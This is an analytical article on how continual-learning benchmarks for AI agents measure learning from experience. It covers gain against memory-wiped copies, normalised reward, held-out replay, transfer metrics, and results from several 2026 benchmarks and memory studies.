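One transcript suggests that the agents were at least partly to blame. The fifteenth dataset had no columns on family history, cognition or a protein ratio, all of which an agent had seen in earlier studies. The agent decided that the 28 groups defined by those traits "don't apply here", gave all 28 the same survival estimates and scored 0.005 bits.

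A single transcript can't rule out other explanations. The datasets might be too small or too biased for anyone to recover the structure, or the task might be too hard without feedback on earlier forecasts. Asawa and colleagues calculated the maximum score from the true survival model, so it shows that knowing the structure would help, but not that an agent could infer it from these 20 datasets.

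A reference learner would give better evidence. A statistician could write a program that has the general form of the survival model built in but not its numerical values, and run it on the same datasets in the same order. If the program improved and an agent did not, the cause would clearly be the agent and not the datasets. The sales task has already passed a similar test, since every system did better on it with memory.

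Human scores could serve the same purpose. Asawa and colleagues list human baselines for some of the tasks as work in progress. Epoch AI, a research group, already compares models with people on EBR-bench, which tests learning over ten playthroughs of the board game Earthborne Rangers. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that no model got much better with practice until Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4, Neon and Carbon. People improve over the same number of games, so there is clearly something to learn, and a model whose score stays flat has failed to learn it.

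### Sequences with planned reuse

A designer can also make sure there is something to learn by building it into the task sequence. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) does this with "compositional streams", in which later tasks can reuse code, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. It compares these with naive streams, which don't guarantee that anything can be reused, in coding, online research and language reasoning.

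For the coding streams, Shu and colleagues took problems from BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro, an existing benchmark that pairs a basic programming problem with a harder one that uses its solution. For example, the basic problem might be to write a function that checks whether a date is valid, and the harder one to clean up a list of dates. An agent that has kept the first function can reuse it in the second problem, while an agent without memory has to write it again. Here too, old benchmark problems make a usable sequence because they are related in a known way.

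Shu and colleagues tested several memory designs on both kinds of stream. The naive streams barely separated the designs, while the compositional streams showed more clearly which ones helped agents learn. This is direct evidence for the argument against careless chaining. A developer who compared memory systems only on a naive stream might wrongly conclude that they were equally good, because the stream contained little that the better ones could use.

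Naive streams are still useful because they can expose memories that make an agent worse, and because some real jobs may resemble them, with tasks that have little in common from one day to the next. A compositional stream shows what an agent can do when reuse is available, but not how often reuse is available in practice. An agent could also do well on a compositional stream by assuming that every new task builds on an old one, which would hurt its performance where tasks are unrelated.

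*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) uses planned reuse to test agents that act in physical settings. It has 168 basic tasks and 100 advanced ones. Before attempting an advanced task, the agent completes two related basic tasks. The benchmark also runs agents on the advanced tasks without practice. The link between practice and test is explicit, but with only two practice tasks per sequence, old knowledge has little chance to go out of date or get lost among irrelevant memories.

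### When the tools change

*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) expands the harness, which stays the same in the designs above while the tasks change. It adds tools, skills (written procedures) and helper agents that each specialise in one kind of work, all in separate streams. Each stream has three to six stages, and everything added at one stage remains available in later ones. The 17 streams contain a total of 802 tasks, 520 tools, 42 skills and 62 helper agents.

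Ke and colleagues wrote no new tasks. They took existing ones from EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of business workflows, and from a more varied benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. For each task they listed the capabilities it requires, then released the most widely used capabilities first and the rarer ones later. If capability c arrives at stage r(c), a task i that requires the set of capabilities Cᵢ enters at stage

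tᵢ = max r(c), taken over every c in Cᵢ.

Each task enters the test at the stage when the last tool it requires arrives. If the tool for searching customer records arrives at stage 1 and the tool for merging them at stage 3, a task that requires both enters at stage 3. Every task is therefore feasible when it first appears and needs at least one new capability. It then stays in the test unchanged as the harness gains tools. Later tasks use rarer tools and may be harder, so the useful comparison is between the same task's results at different stages.

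These guarantees depend on the lists of required capabilities. The tool lists come from the original benchmarks. For the skill lists, Ke and colleagues matched keywords in each task's expected result with keywords in the written procedures, and they acknowledge that a matched skill may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Even the tool lists may be incomplete. An agent running GPT-5 passed 26.0% of the EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks with only the listed tools but 30.2% with all the tools released so far, so some of the unlisted tools apparently helped.

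The benchmark has two modes. In one, the agent starts each stage with no memory of earlier ones. Ke and colleagues call any loss on old tasks "harness-induced forgetting", although this agent has no experience to forget. It does worse because it has more options. In the other mode, the agent practises on some tasks, carries its memories or revised instructions forward, and then takes a test on different tasks. This mode can show whether habits formed with a small set of tools still work with a larger one.

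In one experiment, adding tools gradually made little difference. The best memory method for the tool streams passed 38.6% of the EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks with practice in the normal stages and 37.9% with practice on all the tools from the start, a gap smaller than the margin of error. Ke and colleagues infer that the main difficulty is learning with a large set of tools rather than the set's continued growth.

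### How real the environments are

Asawa and colleagues describe the environments in Continual Learning Bench as "real-world", but only two of the six tasks use real data. The coding task uses real bug reports, and the database contains real Amazon products and reviews, although its confusing column names and the migration are invented. The disease and the furniture retailer are fictional, and the poker opponents follow fixed rules. Experts judged the work realistic, meaning that it resembles what people do in these jobs, not that an agent did it for a real employer.

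An invented environment is useful because its designers know the right answers and can reset it exactly, and because a model can't have seen a fictional disease in training. Headroom is harder to guarantee with real data, as the public code repositories show.

Other benchmarks combine real and simulated elements differently. *Continual Learning Exam* uses real input files but simulated applications. FutureSim, as *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes it, has agents forecast world events while it reveals the news in date order. The events are real, so their complexity isn't designed, but the agent can't influence them, and the test works only if they happened after the model's training data ends. *SCLATE* (2026) provides a common platform where existing agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, can run unmodified, with their own memory systems, through simulated days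 or weeks.

These tests mostly leave out the long task sequences and user reactions that live deployment would add. Sequences in Continual Learning Bench have between 12 and 120 instances, while a person in a job may handle thousands. Real users may also stop asking for things an agent does badly, or explain themselves more carefully after it makes a mistake. Asawa wants to test how well agents learn an individual user's needs, but doubts that current models can simulate users well enough.

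The main drawback of live work is that it can't be repeated. Once an agent has handled a customer's complaint, a tester can't have a memory-wiped copy handle the same complaint under the same conditions. A company could instead assign incoming jobs at random to the experienced agent or the wiped copy. That comparison would be fair, but because the two would face different jobs, it would take many more jobs to detect the same difference.

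## Gain: comparing an agent with a memory-wiped copy of itself

A benchmark can run two copies of an agent on the same instance, one with the state it has built up and one with its memory wiped. Gain is the score with the state minus the score without it.

A total score can't separate what an agent has learned from what it could already do. A smarter model may score higher from the start without being any better at learning, as Asawa pointed out to Snorkel AI in June. Subtracting the score of each model's memory-wiped copy removes that advantage. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, recommends the same comparison to companies that deploy agents, because an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them.

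### From one instance to a percentage

The gain on instance t is

gₜ = rₜ(kept) − rₜ(wiped),

where r is the score. Suppose an agent with notes answers a database question correctly after one query and scores 0.93, while its memory-wiped copy needs four queries and scores 0.73. The gain on that question is 0.20. Adding up the gains over a sequence gives the total gain.

Totals from different tasks aren't comparable, because a poker player can win hundreds of big blinds while a sales forecaster can score at most 12 points. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide by the room each system had for improvement:

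normalised gain = (mean kept − mean wiped) / (maximum − mean wiped)

They note a precedent in education research, Richard Hake's 1998 survey of six thousand physics students. Hake used a test that students took before the course as the baseline, whereas the benchmark uses a memory-wiped copy of the agent.

In the sales task, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 scored 9.573 over 12 instances, with a gain of 4.537. Its memory-wiped copy must have scored 9.573 − 4.537 = 5.036. The means are 0.798 and 0.420, and the maximum is 1, so

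normalised gain = (0.798 − 0.420) / (1 − 0.420) ≈ 0.65.

In terms of forecasting error, keeping state cut the average from 58% of sales to 20%, a reduction of 65%.

Asawa and colleagues write that no in-context configuration matches Claude Code's normalised gains on the sales and database tasks. According to their own tables, this is wrong for sales. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history scored 10.018 on that task with a gain of 4.840, which works out to a normalised gain of 71%. With a notepad it reached 75%. The claim is correct for the database task, where Claude Code's 44% is well above the best full-history result, 32% for Gemini 3 Flash.

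### A fixed baseline for reward

Normalised gain doesn't measure how well a system performs overall. Suppose experience raises one agent's average from 0.2 to 0.6 and another's from 0.6 to 0.8. Both have closed half the distance to a maximum of 1, so both have a normalised gain of 50%, but most people would rather use the agent that scores 0.8.

Asawa and colleagues therefore also report normalised reward. It has the same form as gain, but it replaces each system's own memory-wiped score with a single outside baseline, the score of memory-wiped GPT-5.4 in the plainest harness. If that baseline were 0.4, the two agents would have normalised rewards of 33% and 67%. Dividing by each system's own room for improvement would reproduce the gain. Because the baseline is fixed, a system's reward also stays the same when other systems are added to the benchmark.

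The two measures can have opposite signs. Gemini 3.1 Pro with full history had a gain of 6.2% but a reward of −5.6%. It did better with experience than without, but on average still worse than GPT-5.4 with no experience.

### Twelve systems

The first evaluation covered five models and six ways of keeping state: full conversation history, a page of notes (the notepad), the memory store Mem0, ACE, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. ACE maintains a "playbook" of lessons and updates it after each instance. The two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each keep one conversation going and summarise it when it grows too long.

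Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times on each sequence, except Codex, which they mostly ran once because of cost. The table gives averages over the six tasks, with 95% confidence intervals. The intervals don't account for random variation in the memory-wiped scores, which come from a single run.

| System | Model | Normalised gain (%) | Normalised reward (%) | Cost of one pass through all tasks |
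|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history | Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 ± 4.7 | $7.6 |
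| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 ± 3.4 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 ± 4.1 | $15.2 |

These averages depend heavily on the sales task, which supplies nearly half of the leading system's 25.4%. Without that task, Sonnet 4.6 with full history would average 16%.

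The public leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain with Snorkel AI still listed only these twelve systems in late November 2026, so it doesn't show what current models can do. Its averages differ from the paper's. On the leaderboard, Sonnet 4.6 with full history ties with Claude Code at 24.1%, and the GPT-5.4 notepad has a gain of 15.6%, twice the figure in the paper. It's unclear why the averages differ, since the leaderboard describes the same normalisation method and its scores for the radio task are identical to the paper's.

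### Does plain history beat dedicated memory?

The paper's main finding is that keeping the full conversation history works better than using systems built to manage memory. The top row of the table compares different models as well as different memories, so it supports this finding less than it seems to. Asawa and colleagues tested full history with all five models but, to keep costs down, tested Mem0 and ACE only with GPT-5.4. Full history therefore had more chances to be paired with a model that suited the benchmark.

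A fairer test compares memory systems that use the same model. With GPT-5.4, full history and Mem0 are nearly tied, at 20.1% and 20.2%, and the notepad and ACE do much worse. With Sonnet 4.6, full history beats the notepad by seven points. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad is ahead by three points, but that difference is within the margin of error.

Full history and Mem0 tie overall, but their results differ greatly from task to task. The next table gives normalised gains, calculated from the totals in the paper's appendix, for the four GPT-5.4 systems that ran five times.

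| Task | Full history | Mem0 | Notepad | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 38% | 20% | 17% | 0% |
| Coding | 7% | 27% | 6% | 18% |
| Survival forecasting | −2% | −3% | −48% | 13% |
| Database questions | 24% | 36% | 19% | 7% |
| Poker | −4% | −2% | 0% | 0% |
| Sales forecasting | 57% | 42% | 53% | 13% |

Full history has the highest gain on only two of the six tasks, radio and sales. In both, an agent does better by combining many past observations, and a system that fetches ten memories at a time may miss some of them. Mem0 does better on the coding and database tasks, where remembering one or two facts can save a lot of searching. This explanation fits the numbers, but nobody has tested it, and the coding results are noisy.

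The evidence shows that elaborate memory can be poor value, but it doesn't support a general rule that plain history is best. With the same model, ACE cost 3.4 times as much as full history and had less than half the gain. Snorkel AI's interview describes a system with eight times the cost and a third of the gain, but that seems to mix two comparisons. ACE cost eight times as much as Gemini 3 Flash with full history, for about half the gain, and twice as much as Sonnet 4.6 with full history, for a third of the gain.

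### Winning at poker without learning

The poker task shows most clearly why reward and gain need to be reported together. Sonnet 4.6 with full history won 340 big blinds over 120 hands, the second-highest total, while its memory-wiped copy won 317. The gain of 23 has a standard error of almost 20, so the model may have learned nothing about its opponents and won because it was already good at poker.

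Gemini 3.1 Pro won 76 big blinds with full history, and its memory-wiped copy won 43.5, a gain of 33 with a standard error of 4. That gain is larger than Sonnet's and much more certain. A ranking by winnings would put Sonnet far ahead, even though, of the two, only Gemini shows good evidence of learning.

Sonnet 4.6 did far worse with a notepad than without one, winning 115 big blinds instead of 317, a gain of −202. The opponents change during the sequence, so outdated notes may have hurt its play, though the scores alone don't show this. For example, notes about a player who calls every bet would be bad advice against one who folds easily.

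Asawa and colleagues conclude that accumulated state "frequently hurts rather than helps". Gain is negative in 16 of the 72 combinations of system and task. All 16 are in poker, coding and survival forecasting, and many of these losses are small enough to be noise. In the other three tasks, no system did worse with its state than without it.

*The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites another study with a negative gain, in which the facts changed partway through. After the change, an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

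### Anthropic's experiments with newer models

Anthropic has used the benchmark's database task to study how its models write notes. Lance Martin's post "Designing loops with Fable 5" reported the first results in June 2026, with the release of Fable 5. Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough* describes the post. The agents shared a file system across sessions, where they could store what they learned.

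The models differed in how often they checked their notes. According to AI Architecture Hub's *How to Build Self‑Correcting Loops with Claude Code’s Fable 5*, Sonnet 4.6 mostly logged failures and untested guesses. Opus 4.7 flagged uncertainties, such as whether a price was in cents, but verified only 7% to 33% of them. Fable 5 verified up to 73% and turned the results into general rules.

Asawa told Snorkel AI that Fable 5 outperformed Opus and Sonnet in this test and said this result validated the benchmark. The ranking alone is weak evidence of better learning because a stronger model may answer more questions correctly even without notes, which is Asawa's reason for using gain.

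Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), published on November 6, includes the missing comparison for later models. Each question starts a fresh session. The agent queries the database, answers, learns the correct answer and may then write notes. Only the folder of notes survives into the next session, and the baseline agent has no such folder. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary, gives the average scores:

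| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |

All three gains are large, but the newer models gain less. With notes, they score about the same as Opus 5, and they start from a higher score without notes. A smaller gain can therefore mean that a model has less left to learn, not that it is worse at learning.

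Memory-wiped scores have risen sharply since the benchmark's launch. In the first evaluation they averaged between 0.09 and 0.21 per question, and the best system with memory averaged 0.55. Opus 5.5 now scores 0.655 without memory. The harness has also changed, so the rise isn't due to the models alone. But the database task was designed so that scores could improve little except through learning, and stronger models apparently now achieve much of that improvement without memory.

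Normalised gain depends on the maximum score assumed. With a maximum of 1, Opus 5.5 has a gain of 53%. If every question takes at least one query, the highest attainable average is 14/15, or 0.933, and the same scores give a gain of 66%.

Instructions made a big difference for some models. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, says that Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, compared with nine times out of ten for Sonnet 5. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its guesses nearly doubled its score. These are presumably the scores Lorica gives for "an older model", 0.364 and 0.641. The model and the questions were the same, so a low gain doesn't prove that a model can't learn from its notes, because it may not be opening them.

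Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 needed no instruction beyond being told that a memory folder existed. A stricter instruction to record only failures removed most of their gain. Such notes would leave out the table names and queries that had worked, which are probably the most useful things to remember.

Anthropic's comparison of two models playing the video game *Pokémon Red* is harder to interpret. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 memory files and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a top-level summary, and had won four badges. Sonnet's files recorded battles and items that soon went out of date, and it once spent 17 steps reorganising them without making a move. But Fable 5 is a far stronger model and might have beaten Sonnet 3.7 with no files at all. Measuring how much the notes contributed would require comparing Fable 5 with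 a memory-wiped copy of itself.

In another game, *Slay the Spire*, Anthropic found that memory helped Fable 5 about three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8, according to jc-aiwiki. monkfrom.earth's *Claude Fable 5* traces the figure to Anthropic's launch announcement. The ratio is hard to judge without the underlying scores, because both gains could be small.

Anthropic also tested "dreaming", in which a model reviews its old logs between sessions to correct and reorganise its notes. In *Pokémon Red*, the agent kept going the wrong way because a note put a building on the wrong side of a mountain, until it caught the error in a review. Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria on 25 questions about company documents when it had a linked wiki and search, and 53% with search alone. The wiki had no clear benefit on a task where a single document usually contained the answer.

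In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post on the blog of the vendor Hatchery, Kumar (2026) argues for simpler memory systems. He reports that an agent searching its own raw logs beat specialised memory systems, and that dreaming added nothing with strong models. This fits the launch results for plain history better than it fits Anthropic's wiki result. However, the two sets of experiments used different tasks, and a wiki should help most when an answer is scattered over many documents.

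### Does gain show learning?

The argument from a positive gain to learning has four premises:

- The two copies differ only in the state carried over from earlier instances.
- Their scores differ by more than luck would explain.
- The state helps because of what it contains.
- The memory-wiped copy performs as the agent normally would without experience.

If all four premises hold, the agent picked up something in the earlier instances that improved its work on the later ones. Repeated runs provide a statistical test for luck, but the other three premises depend on how the benchmark works.

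Wiping an agent's memory also shortens its context, so a positive gain could come from the difference in length alone. But in experiments by Froger and colleagues, long sessions mostly left success rates unchanged or lowered them. Extra length is therefore more likely to hide learning than to produce a false gain, at least for the models they tested. Anthropic's design also reduces the difference in length, because both copies start each question in a fresh session and the notes are much shorter than a full history.

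In the sales task, files stay in the agent's workspace from year to year, so an agent that saves each year's data soon has several years of it, while its memory-wiped copy has only one. A simple script that stored every file and refitted the same formula each year would also show a gain. The improvement would be real and would come from experience, but the script wouldn't have worked out anything about how to forecast. Because the sales task contributes so much to the average gain, some of the benchmark's best results may come more from saving data than from working out better ways to forecast.

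In the database task, Asawa and colleagues found that the memory-wiped copy often scored zero while the experienced agent still scored above zero. They describe this gain as the baseline failing rather than the stateful agent improving. But if an agent fails question 30 without experience and succeeds with it, a learning test should detect that benefit. When later questions are harder, an agent can learn a great deal and still have a flat score.

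The objection is stronger when the wiped copy does worse than the same model normally would. In the survival task, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of any system, 0.80 bits. But it scored −0.78 with its notes, which is worse than predicting the same average for every patient group. The gain was positive only because the wiped copy scored −1.58. In the full-history harness, the same model scored 0.58 with its memory wiped. Perhaps the empty notepad made the forecasts worse, or the wiped copy had a bad run. In either case, the reward of −0.78 shows that the notes didn't make this system a good forecaster.

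Dividing by headroom can turn a small difference into a large percentage. On the survival task, the GPT-5.4 notepad scored 0.9 bits lower than its memory-wiped copy, spread over 20 datasets. The wiped copy had scored 1.38 out of a possible 3.24, leaving headroom of 1.86, so the loss became −48%. This lowered the notepad's six-task average from about 16% to 8%, below ACE's. No tested system extracted the structure of this task, so the result is probably weak evidence of how well notepads support learning.

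The formula also caps gains at 100% but puts no limit on losses. For example, if a wiped copy scores 0.9 out of 1 and the experienced agent scores 0.7, the normalised gain is −200%. Dividing by headroom is still reasonable for comparing tasks with different units, as long as readers can also see the raw scores, which are in the paper's appendix.

A positive total gain doesn't show that an agent keeps improving. In an August talk published by Snorkel AI, Asawa said that learning should look like a curve that rises with experience. But three agents that each work through ten instances could all have a total gain of 2.0 with very different curves. One gains 0.2 on every instance. Another gains nothing on the first five and 0.4 on each of the last five. The third gains 0.4 on each of the first five and then nothing, because its knowledge has gone out of date.

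The gains on individual instances can distinguish these agents, and Asawa and colleagues publish curves of these gains for the leading systems. Sonnet 4.6 with full history reached its higher level in the sales task by the third instance and stayed there. In the radio task, its advantage grew steadily as it found more channels. On the first instance, neither copy has any experience, so the expected gain is zero, and a consistent gap there would mean that the two runs differ in some other way.

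An agent's gain can keep rising after it has stopped learning, because subtracting the wiped copy's score doesn't fully cancel the difficulty of an instance. The agent can gain at most 0.1 on an easy instance where the wiped copy scores 0.9, but up to 0.7 on a hard one where the copy scores 0.3. An agent that learned everything useful on the first day may therefore show larger gains as the instances get harder. To find out whether its knowledge is still growing, a tester has to give the agent the same instances at different stages of its experience.

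## Held-out replay: testing saved copies of the agent on fixed tasks

In held-out replay, a tester saves copies of an agent at several points as it works, runs every copy on the same fixed set of tasks and compares the scores. Using the same tasks ensures that a later copy can't score higher just because it got easier ones.

Held-out replay is only a test, and the agent must not learn from it. Experience replay has a similar name but is a training method, in which Si and Qin's networks kept training on stored examples of old tasks.

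### The procedure

1. Save the agent before its first task and at set points afterwards, for example after every ten tasks. Save the environment too.
2. For each test task, load a saved copy of the agent and put the environment in the same starting state.
3. Run the copy, record its score, and delete the copy along with anything it wrote.
4. Compare the scores of the different copies, task by task.

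Deleting the copy after every task matters because a copy that worked through all the test tasks in a row could learn from the first few, which would turn the test into more practice.

In the notation used earlier, each save point is a state A, and the test estimates J(A), the agent's expected score in that state. The copy saved before the first task is the memory-wiped copy used to calculate gain. Replay also tests the states in between, so it can show when the agent improved and whether the improvement lasted. It doesn't show which part of the state caused the improvement.

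Saving a whole agent is technically feasible, and Froger and colleagues did it to train their smaller model. They let the model work until its session exceeded roughly 100,000 tokens, saved the complete state of the agent and the simulated smartphone, and continued eight copies from each save. The same saves could have been used for held-out replay.

### Old tasks, new tasks and unrelated tasks

The choice of test tasks determines what a replay can show. Suppose an agent has answered 20 questions about a company's sales database.

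Asking the same 20 questions again tests retention. If a later copy fails questions that an earlier copy could answer, the agent has lost something. Success is less informative, because the agent may have stored the answers.

To test generalisation, evaluators ask the agent new questions about the same database. The agent can't reuse stored answers, so it has to rely on what it has learned about the database, such as which table holds the prices. This is the best of the tests for measuring learning, provided the new questions depend on the same hidden structure.

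Unrelated tasks, such as fixing a bug in a Python program, test for side effects. The agent's notes on the database can't help with the bug, so the best result is no change in score. A falling score means the notes are making the agent perform worse, perhaps by filling the context or suggesting methods that don't apply.

### Backward and forward transfer

When an agent learns several tasks in stages, a tester can put the replay scores in one table. The entry a(k, j) is the average score on task j of the copy saved after stage k, where stage 0 is the fresh agent. In this invented example, an agent learns three databases one after another, and each column gives its percentage score on a fixed set of unseen questions about one database.

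| Copy saved after | Database 1 | Database 2 | Database 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 0 (fresh) | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Stage 1 | 70 | 45 | 20 |
| Stage 2 | 60 | 75 | 35 |
| Stage 3 | 55 | 65 | 70 |

Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. With T stages, it is

BWT = average of a(T, j) − a(j, j), over j = 1 to T − 1.

In this case, it is [(55 − 70) + (65 − 75)] / 2 = −12.5 points. The agent lost some of what it knew about the first two databases.

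Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on tasks the agent hasn't practised yet:

FWT = average of a(j − 1, j) − a(0, j), over j = 2 to T.

Here it is [(45 − 30) + (35 − 20)] / 2 = 15 points. Working on earlier databases made the agent better at the next one before it had practised on that database.

An agent with negative backward transfer can still perform better than it would have without experience. At the end, this agent scores 55% on the first database, compared with 40% when fresh. Zero backward transfer isn't necessarily good, since an agent that never learned anything would also have zero backward transfer.

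Researchers also use the term "forward transfer" for different quantities. In EvoHarnessBench, which gives agents a growing set of tools, Ke and colleagues use it for the change in score on a stage's test tasks from before to after the agent practises at that stage. In the notation above, this is a(j, j) − a(j − 1, j), or 32.5 points in the example. It measures how much practice helps, whereas the usual formula measures how well the agent performs before it practises.

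### Gains that don't carry over

*Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full procedure. Its SeqMem-Eval framework freezes the model and saves its memory as it works through a sequence of tasks. The framework then tests the saved memories on a fixed set of unseen tasks and on tasks the model has already done. The paper applies this method to eight memory configurations and six datasets, which cover coding, mathematics, software interfaces, engineering, physics and household tasks in a text-based simulator.

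With the small model Qwen3-8B, memory raised the usual measure of success, the average score during the sequence, in 39 of 44 combinations of configuration and dataset. On unseen tasks of the same kind, the final memory raised the score in only 18 combinations and lowered it in 20.

For example, a system called G-Memory raised the score on the software-interface tasks from 64.5% to 80.8% during the sequence. On unseen tasks it scored 67.5%, compared with 67.8% for the model without memory. The sequence may have contained closely related tasks, which made it easy to reuse earlier solutions. The final memory may also have been worse than earlier ones, since Dong and colleagues found that memories from the middle of a sequence sometimes beat the last one on unseen tasks.

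Some of these differences amount to only a few tasks. On the household tasks, a method that makes several attempts at each task raised the score by 26.4 points during the sequence but scored 62.5% on unseen tasks, compared with 75% without memory. All the unseen-task scores on this dataset are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the test set has 24 tasks and the two scores differ by three tasks. The extra attempts must also account for some of the gain during the sequence.

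On unrelated tasks, Dong and colleagues found even weaker generalisation, and memory sometimes left the model worse off than having none.

In one of their retention tests, the model attempts a task, receives feedback, updates its memory and then attempts the same task again. The score often rose by less than five points, and sometimes it fell. Many of the updates evidently recorded what had happened without capturing anything the model could use, even on the task it had just done.

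They also report that forgetting grows as more tasks go by. Their measure subtracts the latest result on a task from the best result so far, which can show forgetting where there is none. If a model always has a 50% chance of solving a task, its average "forgetting" is 25% after two tests and 47% after five, because the best of five results is nearly always a success. Some of the reported growth may come from this effect. Backward transfer avoids this problem because it compares two single results. It also gives some evidence of loss: for one method, which keeps only the last three or ten experiences, backward transfer can turn negative once a task drops out of that window.

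Other memory systems keep old experiences but may fail to retrieve them. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) shows that old and new experiences compete for limited space in the context. A frozen model can therefore lose an ability even though the relevant record is still stored.

### Memories that get worse with rewriting

Testing a series of saved copies can also reveal that performance rose and then fell. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested systems in which a model keeps rewriting its past experience into general lessons. On 50 held-out tasks on a simulated shopping site, one system's success rate was 64% with a memory built from 8 examples but 20% with one built from 128, the same as with no memory. Performance held up much better with raw records of the same kind of experience.

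They saw a similar pattern when coding agents managed their own memory while working through a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule for transforming coloured grids. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No memory | Best save point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

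Zhang and colleagues write that every model ended at or below its score without memory, but Sonnet 5 ended eight points above it. The falls from the peak are also partly due to selection, because the best of several save points is likely to have scored well partly by luck. If the test used 50 puzzles, as in their related experiments, each score has a standard error of up to seven points, and GPT-5.5's rise of two points is too small to distinguish from chance. The rises of 18 points for Sonnet 5 and 22 for GLM 5.2 are more convincing, and so is the fact that all four models fell by at least ten points.

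In a retention test, GPT-5.4 was given the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved without memory, so that it could learn from them. When the model rewrote its memory after each puzzle, its accuracy on the puzzles fell to about 53% by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, which seems to be a slip.) When it summarised all the solutions in one go, its accuracy stayed at 100%. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

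The starting figure of 100% is a little misleading, since Zhang and colleagues chose the puzzles because the model had solved them. They also repeated the test ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory. The model averaged 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one round of rewriting and 38.5% after ten. It solved all 33 at least once without memory and only 20 after ten rounds, but some of that gap would probably appear in a second set of memory-free runs. The drop from 55.1% to 38.5% doesn't depend on how they chose the puzzles and is much larger than the variation between runs.

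### Practice followed by a test

A simpler design tests the agent only before and after practice. In *EmbodiedCLBench*, whose agents do chores in a simulated home, an advanced task combines parts of simpler ones. Its shortest solution takes 12 steps, and the agent is allowed 15. At each step, the agent sees a picture and chooses from a list of actions, some of which are impossible.

Without practice, eight combinations of model and harness completed between 3% and 12% of the advanced tasks, with an average of about 8%. After two related basic tasks, they completed 16% to 52% (average about 35%) when they kept the full record of their practice, and 22% to 38% (average about 30%) when they kept only a short summary they had written themselves.

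These are large gains on unseen tasks, and every combination improved, but it is less clear what the agents learned. One basic task produced most of the benefit, and more practice brought no consistent improvement. That would make sense if the agents had mainly learned how the simulation works, for instance that they have to walk to an object and look at it before picking it up. Having the agents practise on unrelated chores would help settle this. If that raised the scores just as much, the agents weren't combining specific skills from the basic tasks.

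AgentCL (Shu et al.) found much less improvement on held-out tasks. It tested memory designs on tasks outside the practice stream, as well as on streams with and without planned reuse. On the held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agents worse. A design that does well when later tasks reuse earlier solutions may therefore offer little when they don't.

The best results listed for the benchmark show the same pattern. On held-out programming problems, the top accuracy was 71.7% after a stream with planned reuse and 70.8% after one without it. When agents went through the coding tasks a second time, the top accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 66.7% on the first pass. So the best system on the first pass apparently did slightly worse on the second, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

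Much of the contrast with EmbodiedCLBench is probably due to how closely its practice tasks relate to its tests, since its agents practise on just two relevant tasks before each test.

### The 34.7% loss in EvoHarnessBench

EvoHarnessBench measures nearly every entry in the table of a(k, j). At each stage, Ke and colleagues split the new tasks into a practice set and a test set, then rerun the test set at every later stage.

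The largest loss on earlier tasks, 34.7%, came from a stream in which a lead agent, Codex, had no tools and had to pass work to specialist helpers. The number of helpers grew from 2 to 24 over six stages. Codex carried no memory between stages, so the loss came from having more helpers to choose from.

The loss is also small in absolute terms. With all the available helpers, Codex passed only 4.2% of 63 tasks, which is two or three tasks. A relative drop of 34.7% therefore means failing about one more task.

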